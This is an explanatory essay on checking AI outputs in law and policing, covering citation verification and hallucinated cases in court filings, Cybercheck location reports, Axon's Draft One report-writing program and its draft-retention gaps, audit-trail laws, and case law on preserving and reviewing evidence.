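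The table also helps the detective decide what to do next. She can get the Wi-Fi log from the pharmacy and the account records through a legal demand. No record supports the claim that Mr. R. was carrying the phone. Police assumed the same about Jorge Molina when they arrested him, but his stepfather had used his phone. She should spend most of her effort on this claim, perhaps by looking for video of whoever was holding the phone.

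### Four checks on a legal citation

Legal citations are well suited to checking, because authoritative reports of court decisions exist and the standard format already separates the details. A lawyer who cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003) gives the parties, the volume, the first page, the page she relies on, the court and the year. She then has four things to check, each of which takes more work than the one before.

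The easiest check is whether the cited case exists. Software can look up a volume and page in seconds, but it should compare the case names too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page belong to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The lookup must also use a collection of cases independent of the AI tool. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

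Searching for the name alone may turn up a genuine court document even if the case is invented, because judges now list invented cases in their sanctions orders. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented, either. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free collection of American opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter. Software alone can therefore confirm that a citation is genuine, but a person should look further before accusing anyone of making one up.

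The next check is whether the quotation is exact. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a court filing that attributed a sentence about a "nondelegable" duty to supervise to *Zubulake*, a real case whose opinion doesn't contain it. A program can find this kind of error by comparing the quotation with a clean copy of the opinion, though a person may have to deal with brackets and omissions. Page numbers are harder to check because free copies often lack them. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations that Liu and colleagues planted in briefs, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers.

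A lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the proposition, because an opinion may contain the quoted sentence only as a summary of the losing side's argument. Verma tested 14 model configurations by corrupting real citations. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models detected the error at least 93% of the time. When it pointed to the right case but the wrong page, they detected the error only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic.

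The models that caught more errors did not always make better assistants. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but also flagged 35% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages. Suppose a lawyer is checking a brief with 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page. GPT-4o would give her about 36 warnings, of which three would be right. Opus would give her about six, of which two would be right, and would miss the other three errors. Either could help her decide what to read first, but she would still have to read everything. Newer models may do better. Some of the planted errors were also debatable, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

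The last check is whether the case is still good law. A brief could cite *Spinelli* for the two-part test for informants, quote it exactly and describe it correctly, and still be wrong in federal court, because *Gates* abandoned that test. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can quickly raise a warning. According to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener doesn't have this information, so a lawyer normally needs a paid service. She must then read the later decisions to see whether they undermine her point. Some states have kept the two-part test under their own constitutions, so the same citation might still be good in those states' courts.

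A research tool should also be able to report that it has found nothing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from opinions and asked them to pick the holding, or ruling, for which each passage cites a case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious specialized model did so in 30%, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. A wrong "none" usually means the lawyer has to search again, which is less serious than a wrong holding that may end up in a brief.

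Court rules might not require all four checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If that wording is read narrowly, a lawyer could comply and still cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support.

### Fabricated citations in court

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor. About five cases were added a day, though some may be older decisions that had just come to light. The number of bad filings must be higher, because the database leaves out errors that nobody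 noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

In a slightly later count of 2,203 cases, Demir found that 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Checking that the authority exists would not catch those errors. Lawyers also cannot count on newer models to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents and looked for citations that were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate of these errors fell from around 25% for early versions to 1.2% for one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

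Judges have made the same mistakes. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law restricting the teaching of diversity in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the errors, including a nonexistent appellate decision, the wrong parties, text that was not in the law, and declarations by people who did not exist. Anyone in the judge's chambers could have checked these against the court's file and the published law.

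Wingate's court maintained that the errors were "clerical" and had not affected its legal reasoning. That is hard to accept for the errors involving the declarations, because declarations are evidence. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the later preliminary injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

Many firms have responded to such errors with written policies that require lawyers to verify AI output. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, suggests that these policies may not achieve much. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes invented cases in both sides' briefs. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted for Withers, practiced alone and had no AI policy. The city's lead lawyer worked at a firm whose policy required attorneys to verify AI work, and the judge wrote that she had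 disregarded it, according to News From The States. Two local lawyers had also signed the briefs without reviewing them. Two months after the hearing, Wilson filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, uses *Withers* to argue that courts and firms are relying on procedure instead of finding out how often the tools fail. In another example, the law firm Butler Snow said that a lawyer's use of ChatGPT had violated its policy. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies, training and oversight in place, according to Letts in *AI will hallucinate*, a consultant's article, but still apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for invented citations. Judges don't write about the errors that policies prevent, so we can't tell from individual cases how many there are, but the policies clearly don't prevent all errors.

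In *Withers*, the judge could not find some of the cases cited in the briefs and ordered the lawyers to produce copies. A firm could ask for copies before filing. A drafter can sign a statement that she has verified the brief without checking whether the cases exist, but she would find out if she had to attach the cited page of each opinion, downloaded from an established database.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

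Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that the gains from AI may be largely illusory. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, because the tools are disconnected from reality and lawyers must not mislead a court. He concludes that the net value is often negligible, though he calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that he has no new empirical evidence. It adds that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of their work, so its failure at legal research would not make it useless.

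Yuvaraj is right that checking takes time, but a lawyer who finds a case herself also has to read it. Suppose a brief with 20 citations takes her 16 hours by hand, including eight hours of research. With AI, she gets a usable draft in one hour. For each citation, she then spends one minute checking that the case exists, two checking the quotation, six checking that the case supports the point, and nine checking that it is still good law. That is 18 minutes per citation, or six hours for all 20, so the brief takes seven hours instead of 16. Replacing any citations that fail will take more time, but she should still keep a good deal of the saving.

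The calculation changes if the lawyer needs to know what the draft left out. As Williams points out, a reviewer can find an invented case because it is on the page, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling decision that the software missed. She can find that decision only by redoing the research. Repeating her eight hours of research raises the total to 15 hours and saves her only one hour. All these figures are invented, but they suggest that Yuvaraj's hypothesis holds when completeness is important and fails when the lawyer only needs to know that what she has is correct.

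A lawyer could check less if she knew how often a tool made each kind of error on each kind of task. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows this when earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams replies that there isn't adequate evidence on these error rates, and that results from a test on short summaries may not hold for long arguments. If full checking is too expensive, a lawyer can use the tool only for the parts she can verify, or not use it at all.

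The cost of checking also depends on access to the record. A Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free legal database. Americans who represent themselves have no free database with the same coverage, and the paid services are expensive, so checking may well cost them more than the AI tool saves.

Checking citations after filing can take far more work than checking them before. Butler Snow's lawyers could have looked up the five invented cases in a few minutes before filing. After the incident, the firm hired another firm to review the citations in earlier filings by the lawyers involved. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off a case* reports that 28 attorneys went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other incorrect case references.

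### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, which the Canadian company Global Intelligence sold to American police, is a much less favorable case. An investigator entered basic details of a crime, and the software returned a report that identified a suspect and his location. The reports described the networks that a person's "cyber profile" had interacted with. According to WIRED, the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process was entirely automated. He claimed an accuracy above 90%. WIRED also found that the software cost as little as $309 a case. By 2023, police had used it in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states, according to a court decision citing New York prosecutors.

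Its reports could look specific. In a Texas murder investigation, deputies received one that placed a suspect's cyber profile at a wireless printer near the field where they had found the victim's body, on the day they found it, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%. But a printer's brief contact with a phone may leave no record that anyone else can obtain, in which case the detective has nothing to compare with the report. The percentage doesn't help her, because it could refer to the contact with the printer, the link between the profile and the suspect, or his presence in the field.

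A company employee told WIRED that analysts working with the police were "manually replicating and backstopping" the data, and that prosecutions went ahead only on evidence verified in this way. If so, prosecutors could have used the replicated evidence and left Cybercheck out of the trial. The company claimed to work from public sources, but it did not address the objection that these do not usually show whether a device has connected to a particular Wi-Fi network. If they don't show the connection, an analyst can't use them to replicate that finding.

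Defense lawyers could not simply rerun a search themselves. In 2023, an Ohio judge blocked a Cybercheck analysis when Mosher refused to disclose the software's methodology. The following April, lawyers for two men accused of murder in an Akron robbery demanded its code and algorithm. They also alleged that Mosher had lied under oath about his expertise, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Mosher did not respond to the reporters' questions, and a company executive declined to comment, citing ongoing court matters. It is unclear how much of the data behind each report the company kept. An outsider would need that data as well as the method to check a report, because the traces a phone leaves online can disappear within days.

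The evidence reached at least one trial, a murder case in which Mosher testified in November 2022. After lawyers challenged it, a New York judge excluded it in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, and prosecutors elsewhere withdrew it from multiple cases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybercheck* entry. New York state police had cited it in a 2023 complaint that charged Edward Holley with a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that prosecutors had concerns about the evidence and might not be able to use it in court.

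None of this proves that the suspects were innocent or that the reports about them were false. Without the underlying records, neither prosecutors nor defendants could conclusively show whether a report was correct.

### Letting the parties correct the summary

An arbitration award is harder to split into checkable parts than a citation or a location, because it draws on everything that both sides submitted. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025 for documents-only construction cases. According to the association, the system summarizes each side's claims, and the parties can review and correct that summary before there is an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the system's draft and issues the final decision.

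Showing the parties this intermediate step is an easy way to find omissions. Suppose a subcontractor claims $48,000 for extra digging and $6,500 in interest for late payment, and the summary leaves out the interest. The human arbitrator might miss this without rereading the whole file, but the subcontractor would notice in a minute because he knows what he asked for. His knowledge is independent evidence, since he had it before the system produced anything. If he saw only the final award, he would have to work out whether the arbitrator had rejected the interest or never considered it, and by then he might have little chance to reopen the case.

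The parties can confirm only that the system has summarized their arguments accurately. The subcontractor's approval of the summary is not evidence that he did the extra digging or that the contract entitles him to payment for it. The draft award would have to cite the contract clause and dated site records behind each of those findings so that the human arbitrator could check whether they support it.

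## Keeping the records that a later check needs

The site records behind an arbitration award are useful only if someone can still find them when a party questions the award. The same is true of an AI system's inputs and outputs. An audit trail is a protected record of these inputs and outputs, and of who did what with them. An agency has to decide what the trail will include before the system produces its first output, because some of the material exists for only a few minutes.

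For the face search in the pharmacy theft, the police should keep seven things.

| What to save | In the pharmacy case | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | The frame from the shop's video, before anyone cropped or sharpened it | Did editing make the thief look more like the suspect? |
| Model version and settings | The software release, the score cutoff and the state of the photograph database that day | Did a fault that the vendor found later affect this search? |
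| Full output, including rejected candidates | All 40 people, with their scores | Did police ignore someone who scored higher than the man they arrested? |
| Time of each step | When the software ran and when each person saw the results | Did the clerk describe the tattoo before anyone had seen a candidate? |
| Each human edit | Every change to the picture or the result, and who made it | Did the software or an officer turn a possible match into an identification? |
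| Evidence then available | The time card; a note that nobody had asked about the tattoo yet | Did the detective have good grounds to act, or was she lucky? |
| Action taken | The warrant application, the arrest, any alert to another department | Whom did an error harm, and whose files need correcting? |

Agencies can easily forget to record the evidence available at the time, because it isn't part of the software. Without that record, an auditor will judge the detective by what came out later, which is the mistake Justice Stevens warned against in *Gates*. The file should also include the detective's reasons for choosing a candidate. Detective Kilmer's reasons are missing from the record in Osorio's case, so nobody can tell whether they were good.

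A protected record is one that nobody can change unnoticed. One method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different code. If the police give the code to the prosecutor on the day of the search, anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed since then, though a matching code doesn't show that the contents are true.

### Why a rerun does not replace the saved output

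If an agency keeps only the input, it may be unable to reproduce the software's original output in a dispute. For example, a face search run a year later compares the same picture with a different set of photographs, because police keep adding mugshots, and the vendor may have replaced the software too. The new list of matches might leave out the man police arrested, and it could not show whether he originally came first or fortieth.

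A language model's output also depends partly on chance. The model writes a small piece of text at a time, calculating how probable each possible next piece is and then usually picking one of the likelier ones at random. The same recording can therefore produce two different narratives.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One, Axon's report-writing program. The program wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, she had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

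Suppose the program makes this mistake in one of every 20 drafts from that recording, and the mistake ends up in a signed report. An auditor who reruns the recording once has a 95% chance of getting a draft without it, and might wrongly conclude that the officer invented the threats. She would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If she did see it, she would know that the program can make this mistake, but the officer might still have typed it himself. Reruns can't recover the draft that the officer read, though they can help validate the current version of the program.

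### How Draft One turns audio into a report

The ACLU (2024) described Draft One as using OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn a transcript of body-camera audio into a first-person police narrative. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can choose one or more recordings, enter the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, and pick a length of about 200 to 800 words.

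The program then suggests details that might be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes for it to work into the narrative. In Axon's own records software, it also uses what the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. The program leaves marked gaps where the audio did not supply a necessary fact. The officer edits the draft, types his name under a statement that it accurately represents his recollection, and submits it or copies it into the department's own system. Some departments also let officers generate a draft from notes without a recording.

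After investigating police records and Axon's manuals, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and no log showed which words the program had written. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

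Another Axon official replied that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every draft either. That is true, but an officer's own drafts contain only what he put there, and a lawyer can ask him about them. A language model can add things that nobody said. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes testimony about a medical program that recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a similar error appears in a police report, it is important to know whether the officer or the program wrote it, and the answer may clear the officer.

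Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025) describes using a language model to compare drafts with the reports that officers submitted, to improve the product. Axon may keep summaries of the edits for up to seven years. Because it removes personal details from the summaries, nobody could use them to establish who wrote a sentence in a particular report, but Axon could use them to learn what kinds of mistakes officers usually correct.

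EFF also found that some departments could not identify their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said theirs were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. In Frederick, Colorado, a sergeant said the police could isolate AI-drafted reports while the automatic disclosure was on but not after they turned it off, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records.

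### Draft retention since December 2025

In response to new legislation, Axon scheduled a Draft One feature for December 2025 that keeps the original AI draft. According to the company's 2026 guide, the feature is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. A department that buys Draft One and doesn't turn the feature on will therefore still lose the original drafts.

When the setting is on, an administrator can download a plain text file with the original draft and "relevant metadata". The guide doesn't specify whether that includes the model version, so a department should ask. The program saves the unedited draft that the officer saw before inserting it into the report, but none of the versions between that draft and the signed report. A department can still compare the two to see what changed overall.

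The failure to save the officer's typed and dictated notes is a more serious omission. The audit trail records whether he supplied any, but Axon stores neither the sound nor the text. Suppose the original draft contains the sentence "I smelled alcohol on his breath", and nobody mentions alcohol in the recording. The officer may have put it in his notes, or the program may have made it up. Without the notes, a reviewer can't tell which from the saved draft or by running the program again.

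Other parts of the audit trail have improved since EFF investigated. Administrators can now produce a department-wide report of Draft One use. The log also includes the incident type the officer entered. If a department blocks drafts for felonies, an auditor can see that an officer asked for one, was refused, changed the charge level and tried again.

Departments can still lose saved drafts through a second setting, which deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. With this setting on, a department that keeps recordings for two years and reports for seven would have no draft to compare with the report during the last five of those seven years. Axon warns departments in this position to leave the setting off. When staff partially seal a record in Axon's own system by redacting the narrative, the system also deletes the original draft unless someone downloads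 it first.

### What the recording can still corroborate

If the draft is gone, the recording can still settle many disputes about what happened. In the Australian test, it showed that the woman had denied any threats. It can also confirm when someone spoke, whether the officer read a suspect his rights, and whether a "yeah" was an admission or a sign that the suspect was listening.

Draft One works from the audio and does not process the video, as EFF points out, so the video is the best evidence for checking a draft because transcription errors cannot have affected it. The transcript is a poor substitute, because the program wrote its narrative from it and a misheard word will appear in both. An auditor should watch and listen to the recording. Some officers may be unable to, because when a department creates a new role in Axon's system, the default permissions let people in that role read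 transcripts, and so use Draft One, but not view the recordings.

A recording can't confirm a smell, something outside the camera's view, or what the officer believed when he decided to search a car. It also can't show which words in his report he supplied from memory. If the signed report includes the suspect "reached toward his waistband" and the camera was pointing at a wall, the officer may have remembered the movement, or he may have read it in the AI's draft and left it in. An officer whose testimony contradicts his report could also claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and without the draft it would be hard to prove him wrong, as EFF observed in its review of 2025.

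Even with the draft, the signed report is weak evidence of independent memory, because the officer read the program's version before he attested to his own. According to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*, the ACLU says officers should record their memories before an AI account contaminates them. The ACLU opposes letting police use AI drafts at all, but wherever they do, recording memories first is worth adopting, because an account the officer gave before reading the draft cannot have copied its mistakes.

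### The laws in California and Utah

California's SB 524 became law in October 2025 and is now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. An officer who uses AI to write any part of an official report must name the program, disclose its use and sign to verify that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the program and any footage put into it. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and organizations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it.

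This is a much better record than most departments had before, but it has gaps. The section requires a department to identify the footage but not to keep it, and it doesn't mention notes, settings or model versions. The "first draft" rule may also fail when an officer generates more than one draft. Suppose the first is too short, so he clicks a button for a longer one and edits that. If the department keeps only the first, an auditor comparing it with the signed report will think the officer wrote everything the program added in the second. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced by the legislative tracking service Legiplex, would have required departments to keep all drafts before the final report. The legislature should have kept that rule, at least for drafts that a program wrote.

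The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on May 7, 2025. It requires a disclaimer on any police record that contains AI-generated content, and a certification that the record's author has read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Departments do not have to keep drafts. A 2026 Utah bill would have made departments publish which safeguard settings they use. It passed the state Senate without opposition, but FastDemocracy's legislative history suggests that it never passed the House.

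In November 2026, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona found a disclaimer about AI use insufficient in a drunk-driving case. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the state trooper's statement disclosed the use of a program called Truleo and said that all the facts came from the trooper's own account. But that account was not in the file. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the trooper or the program had written the allegations, and he released the suspect.

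In a second case, from the town of Gilbert, an officer had disclosed using Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanors but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the program had contributed. He rejected the felony charge because of what the narrative described, so a saved draft might not have changed that decision. But he could have used the draft to determine, at least in part, how much the program had written. In the drunk-driving case, he would also have needed to see what the trooper gave the program.

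### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not expressly include similarity scores or the candidates whom police rejected.

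Article 19 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organization that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months may be too short for a criminal case. In Osorio's case, more than eight months passed between the crime and the end of the prosecution. If the detective had run his search in the first week and the log had been kept for exactly six months, it would have been deleted about two months before Osorio was cleared. Police could avoid this by basing the retention period on how long cases and appeals normally take.

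These articles do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include many police systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as machinery. The Act's list of police uses does not specifically mention drafting reports, so it is unclear whether a program like Draft One would count as high-risk and whether a European department would have to keep the drafts. The department might also have no easy way to keep them, because Axon currently offers its draft-retention feature only in the United States.

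### *California v. Trombetta*

American police generally have no constitutional duty to keep material just because a defendant might want to retest it. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), officers had tested drivers' breath with an Intoxilyzer, a machine that measured the alcohol and then flushed the breath away. The drivers argued that the police should have saved samples, which was technically possible, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Constitution did not require this.

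The Court limited the duty to evidence that meets two conditions. Its value to the defense must have been apparent before the police destroyed it, and the defendant must have no reasonable way to get comparable evidence. The breath samples met neither condition. The Court thought a second test would almost certainly have confirmed the first, and the drivers could still inspect the machine, examine its calibration records and question the officer who operated it.

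The police in *Trombetta* kept the machine's output and lost the input. With Draft One, a department that has turned off draft retention may keep the input (the recording) and lose the output (the draft). A defendant would have a good argument on the second condition, because neither the recording nor a rerun can reproduce the text that the officer read, and a narrative has no calibration record. The first condition is much harder to meet, since an officer who closes a browser window will rarely know that the draft would have helped the defense.

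*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) adds another obstacle. If lost evidence was only potentially useful, the defendant must show that the police acted in bad faith. Axon's remark about "disclosure headaches" is weak evidence of an officer's motives because it concerns a company's design decision. Defendants will therefore probably have to rely on laws like California's, or on a department's own policy, to have the drafts kept. The trial court would then decide whether defendants can see them.

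### Privacy, cost and disclosure

The argument for deleting records is strongest when they concern people who did nothing wrong. Thirty-nine of the 40 people on the pharmacy candidate list are innocent, and a careless reader might treat them all as former suspects. The department could store the list and its photographs separately from the case papers, restrict access, log each viewing and delete the list when the case and any appeals are over.

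Keeping drafts can also harm people. A false statement that a man threatened a woman's life could embarrass or endanger him even if the officer removed it before signing. California addresses part of this risk by restricting what vendors may do with the information they process. Under state law, an AI draft is also not the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to attribute the program's mistake to the officer.

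Text costs little to store. An 800-word draft is about five kilobytes, so 100,000 drafts would need about half a gigabyte, less than many body cameras record in an hour. Staff time is more expensive. When EFF requested AI-drafted reports from two agencies that could find them, the estimated fees were so high that it settled for ten. Video costs more to store and to redact. A department that can't keep all of it should at least keep the recordings behind reports that led to an arrest or a charge.

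Keeping drafts does create the disclosure problem that Axon mentioned. Defense lawyers will compare the drafts with the final reports, and prosecutors will have to explain differences that are often harmless. But some differences will reveal errors that a court ought to know about, and a department can't keep only the drafts that help its officers.

A department could also sample saved drafts later to find out how well the program works. Phoenix is testing Draft One until December 31, 2026. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists measures that include overtime, response times and the time spent on reports, but not the number of errors officers correct. If the department has kept the original drafts, it could still count those errors after the pilot ends.

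### A minimum record for one AI-drafted report

Suppose Officer Reyes answers a domestic call on March 3 and uses a program to draft her report. Her department should be able to produce the following:

- **Recording:** the original video and audio from 9:38 to 10:06 p.m., and the transcript as the program received it.
- **Her own account:** what she remembered at 10:05 p.m., before she saw any draft.
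- **Other input:** her typed and dictated notes, the incident type and charge level she selected, and the report fields she had already filled in.
- **Software:** the program's name and version, and the department's settings that night.
- **Drafts:** every draft the program produced, including any she discarded, with the time of each.
- **Edits:** a comparison of the draft she used with the signed report, showing, for instance, that she changed "had made threats" to "had made no threats", and any changes by her supervisor.
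- **Evidence then available:** the emergency call and the witnesses' names, with a note that she had not yet spoken to the neighbor.
- **Action:** the signed report, whether she made an arrest, and when the prosecutor received the file.

The department should keep these records for as long as it keeps the report. It may need Axon's help with the software version, particularly as the company is building a feature that learns each agency's preferred style from its officers' past edits. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the program will apply those preferences to future drafts, so the department should also record the learned preferences in force on March 3.

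Since Draft One doesn't store notes, Reyes would have to save hers somewhere else. Her own account is easier to preserve, because she can say it aloud before she switches off the camera. Axon already recommends doing this to improve the drafts. The recording would show what she remembered before the program wrote anything, though it would not be independent evidence that her account is true.

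## Checking before anyone acts on the output

Officer Reyes can record what she remembers before she opens a draft, because nobody needs her report that minute. An officer who learns from an alert that a wanted man is walking past may have only a few seconds. A real-time check is possible if:

*wait in the queue + time to get the outside evidence + time to compare it with the output < time until someone has to act*

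Agencies can easily misjudge how long they can wait by basing it on how soon they would like to act. In the pharmacy theft, the detective could arrest the warehouse worker tonight, but the theft is over, and a man with a job and a fixed address will probably still be there on Friday. She has days to check, and the time card takes a few hours to get. By contrast, a school that receives an alert about a gun may have less than a minute.

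The deadline for checking should depend on the harm that waiting would do. Let *p* be the probability that the output is right, *D* the harm from delay if it is right, and *W* the harm from acting if it is wrong. Acting before checking makes sense only if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. Suppose a casino's software is 90% likely to be right that a customer is a banned trespasser, half an hour's delay would do one unit of harm, and a wrongful arrest would do 50. Then *p* × *D* is 0.9 and (1 − *p*) × *W* is 5, so the police should check first. If the customer might be about to shoot someone, *D* is so large that acting at once could be right even if *p* is low.

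These units are rough guesses, but *W* clearly depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. An agency can therefore accept a weaker check when it plans a reversible action.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose a system produces 120 alerts an hour and a reviewer needs 60 seconds for each. Two reviewers would be busy for the whole hour, so any burst creates a backlog they can't clear. If 30 extra alerts arrive in ten minutes, the reviewers fall 30 behind. They clear two a minute, so every later alert waits 15 minutes. A third reviewer called in at that point would need half an hour to clear the backlog.

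Bursts happen even on ordinary days, because alerts that arrive at random sometimes arrive close together. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and reviews that vary around an average of one minute, gives these results:

| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before a review begins | Alerts that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |
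| 3 | 27 seconds | 16% |
| 4 | 5 seconds | 2% |

Three reviewers would be plenty for a benefits office, but a team watching a station exit might need four at a time. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, so four posts need about 19 employees, not counting cover for vacations. A manager could halve the work by allowing only 30 seconds per alert. That helps only if reviewers can look at the outside evidence in that time, and hurrying may make them less accurate.

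### Why "we had no time" may be the wrong explanation

An agency that says it cannot check an output should identify the obstacle, because hiring more reviewers solves only one of these problems.

| Obstacle | Example | What could help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | A wanted man is about to walk out of sight | Evidence gathered in advance; a milder first step | More reviewers, if there is no queue |
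| Too many outputs | Cameras examine every passing driver | More reviewers; a stricter filter; fewer cameras | A longer deadline, if alerts keep arriving faster than reviewers clear them |
| No access to the evidence | Another company holds the log, or, as with most gunshot alerts, the evidence appears only once officers arrive | An agreement with the company before buying the system | Asking reviewers to look harder at the output |
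| A legal bar | An officer may not open the flagged file | A warrant or the owner's consent | In some courts, being almost certain what the file contains |

### *United States v. Wilson*

In 2015, Google's software compared the hashes, or file codes, of Luke Wilson's email attachments with a stored list. Four matched images that Google employees had earlier classified as child sexual abuse. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's files before the company reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwarded them, still unopened, to a police task force in San Diego. An officer, Agent Thompson, opened them without a warrant. He confirmed that they showed child abuse and described them when he applied to search Wilson's email account.

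Thompson's review was an excellent check on the software because he compared its output with the files themselves. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that he had needed a warrant first and vacated Wilson's conviction. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so police may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made. Thompson went beyond Google's search because he learned exactly what the images showed, while Google had reported only a general category, and because he viewed files that no Google employee or other investigator had viewed. The government argued that a Google employee had previously seen identical images, but the court replied that those images came from other people's files and that Wilson still had a right to privacy in his own.

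An officer therefore has to ask a judge for permission to check the output, and the judge has to decide before it has been checked. Validating the software can help, because the Ninth Circuit said that its reliability is relevant to whether there is probable cause for a warrant. Thompson's application did not explain how Google had identified the images, and the judges thought that more information about its screening process might have been enough. A police force that regularly receives such reports should ask the company for that information in advance, including how often its matches are wrong. Thompson testified that the San Diego task force now gets a warrant before opening files that the company has not viewed.

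The wait for a warrant will often be short compared with other delays. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google reported 156 matching files, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. The report then sat in a Virginia sheriff's office for about six months. After it reached another department, a detective opened at least three of the 125 unviewed files without a warrant. The court held that this search was unlawful, but it let prosecutors use evidence that police found months later because the connection to the search was too weak to justify excluding it. The detective could probably have avoided the problem by starting with the 31 opened files, which Google's report identified.

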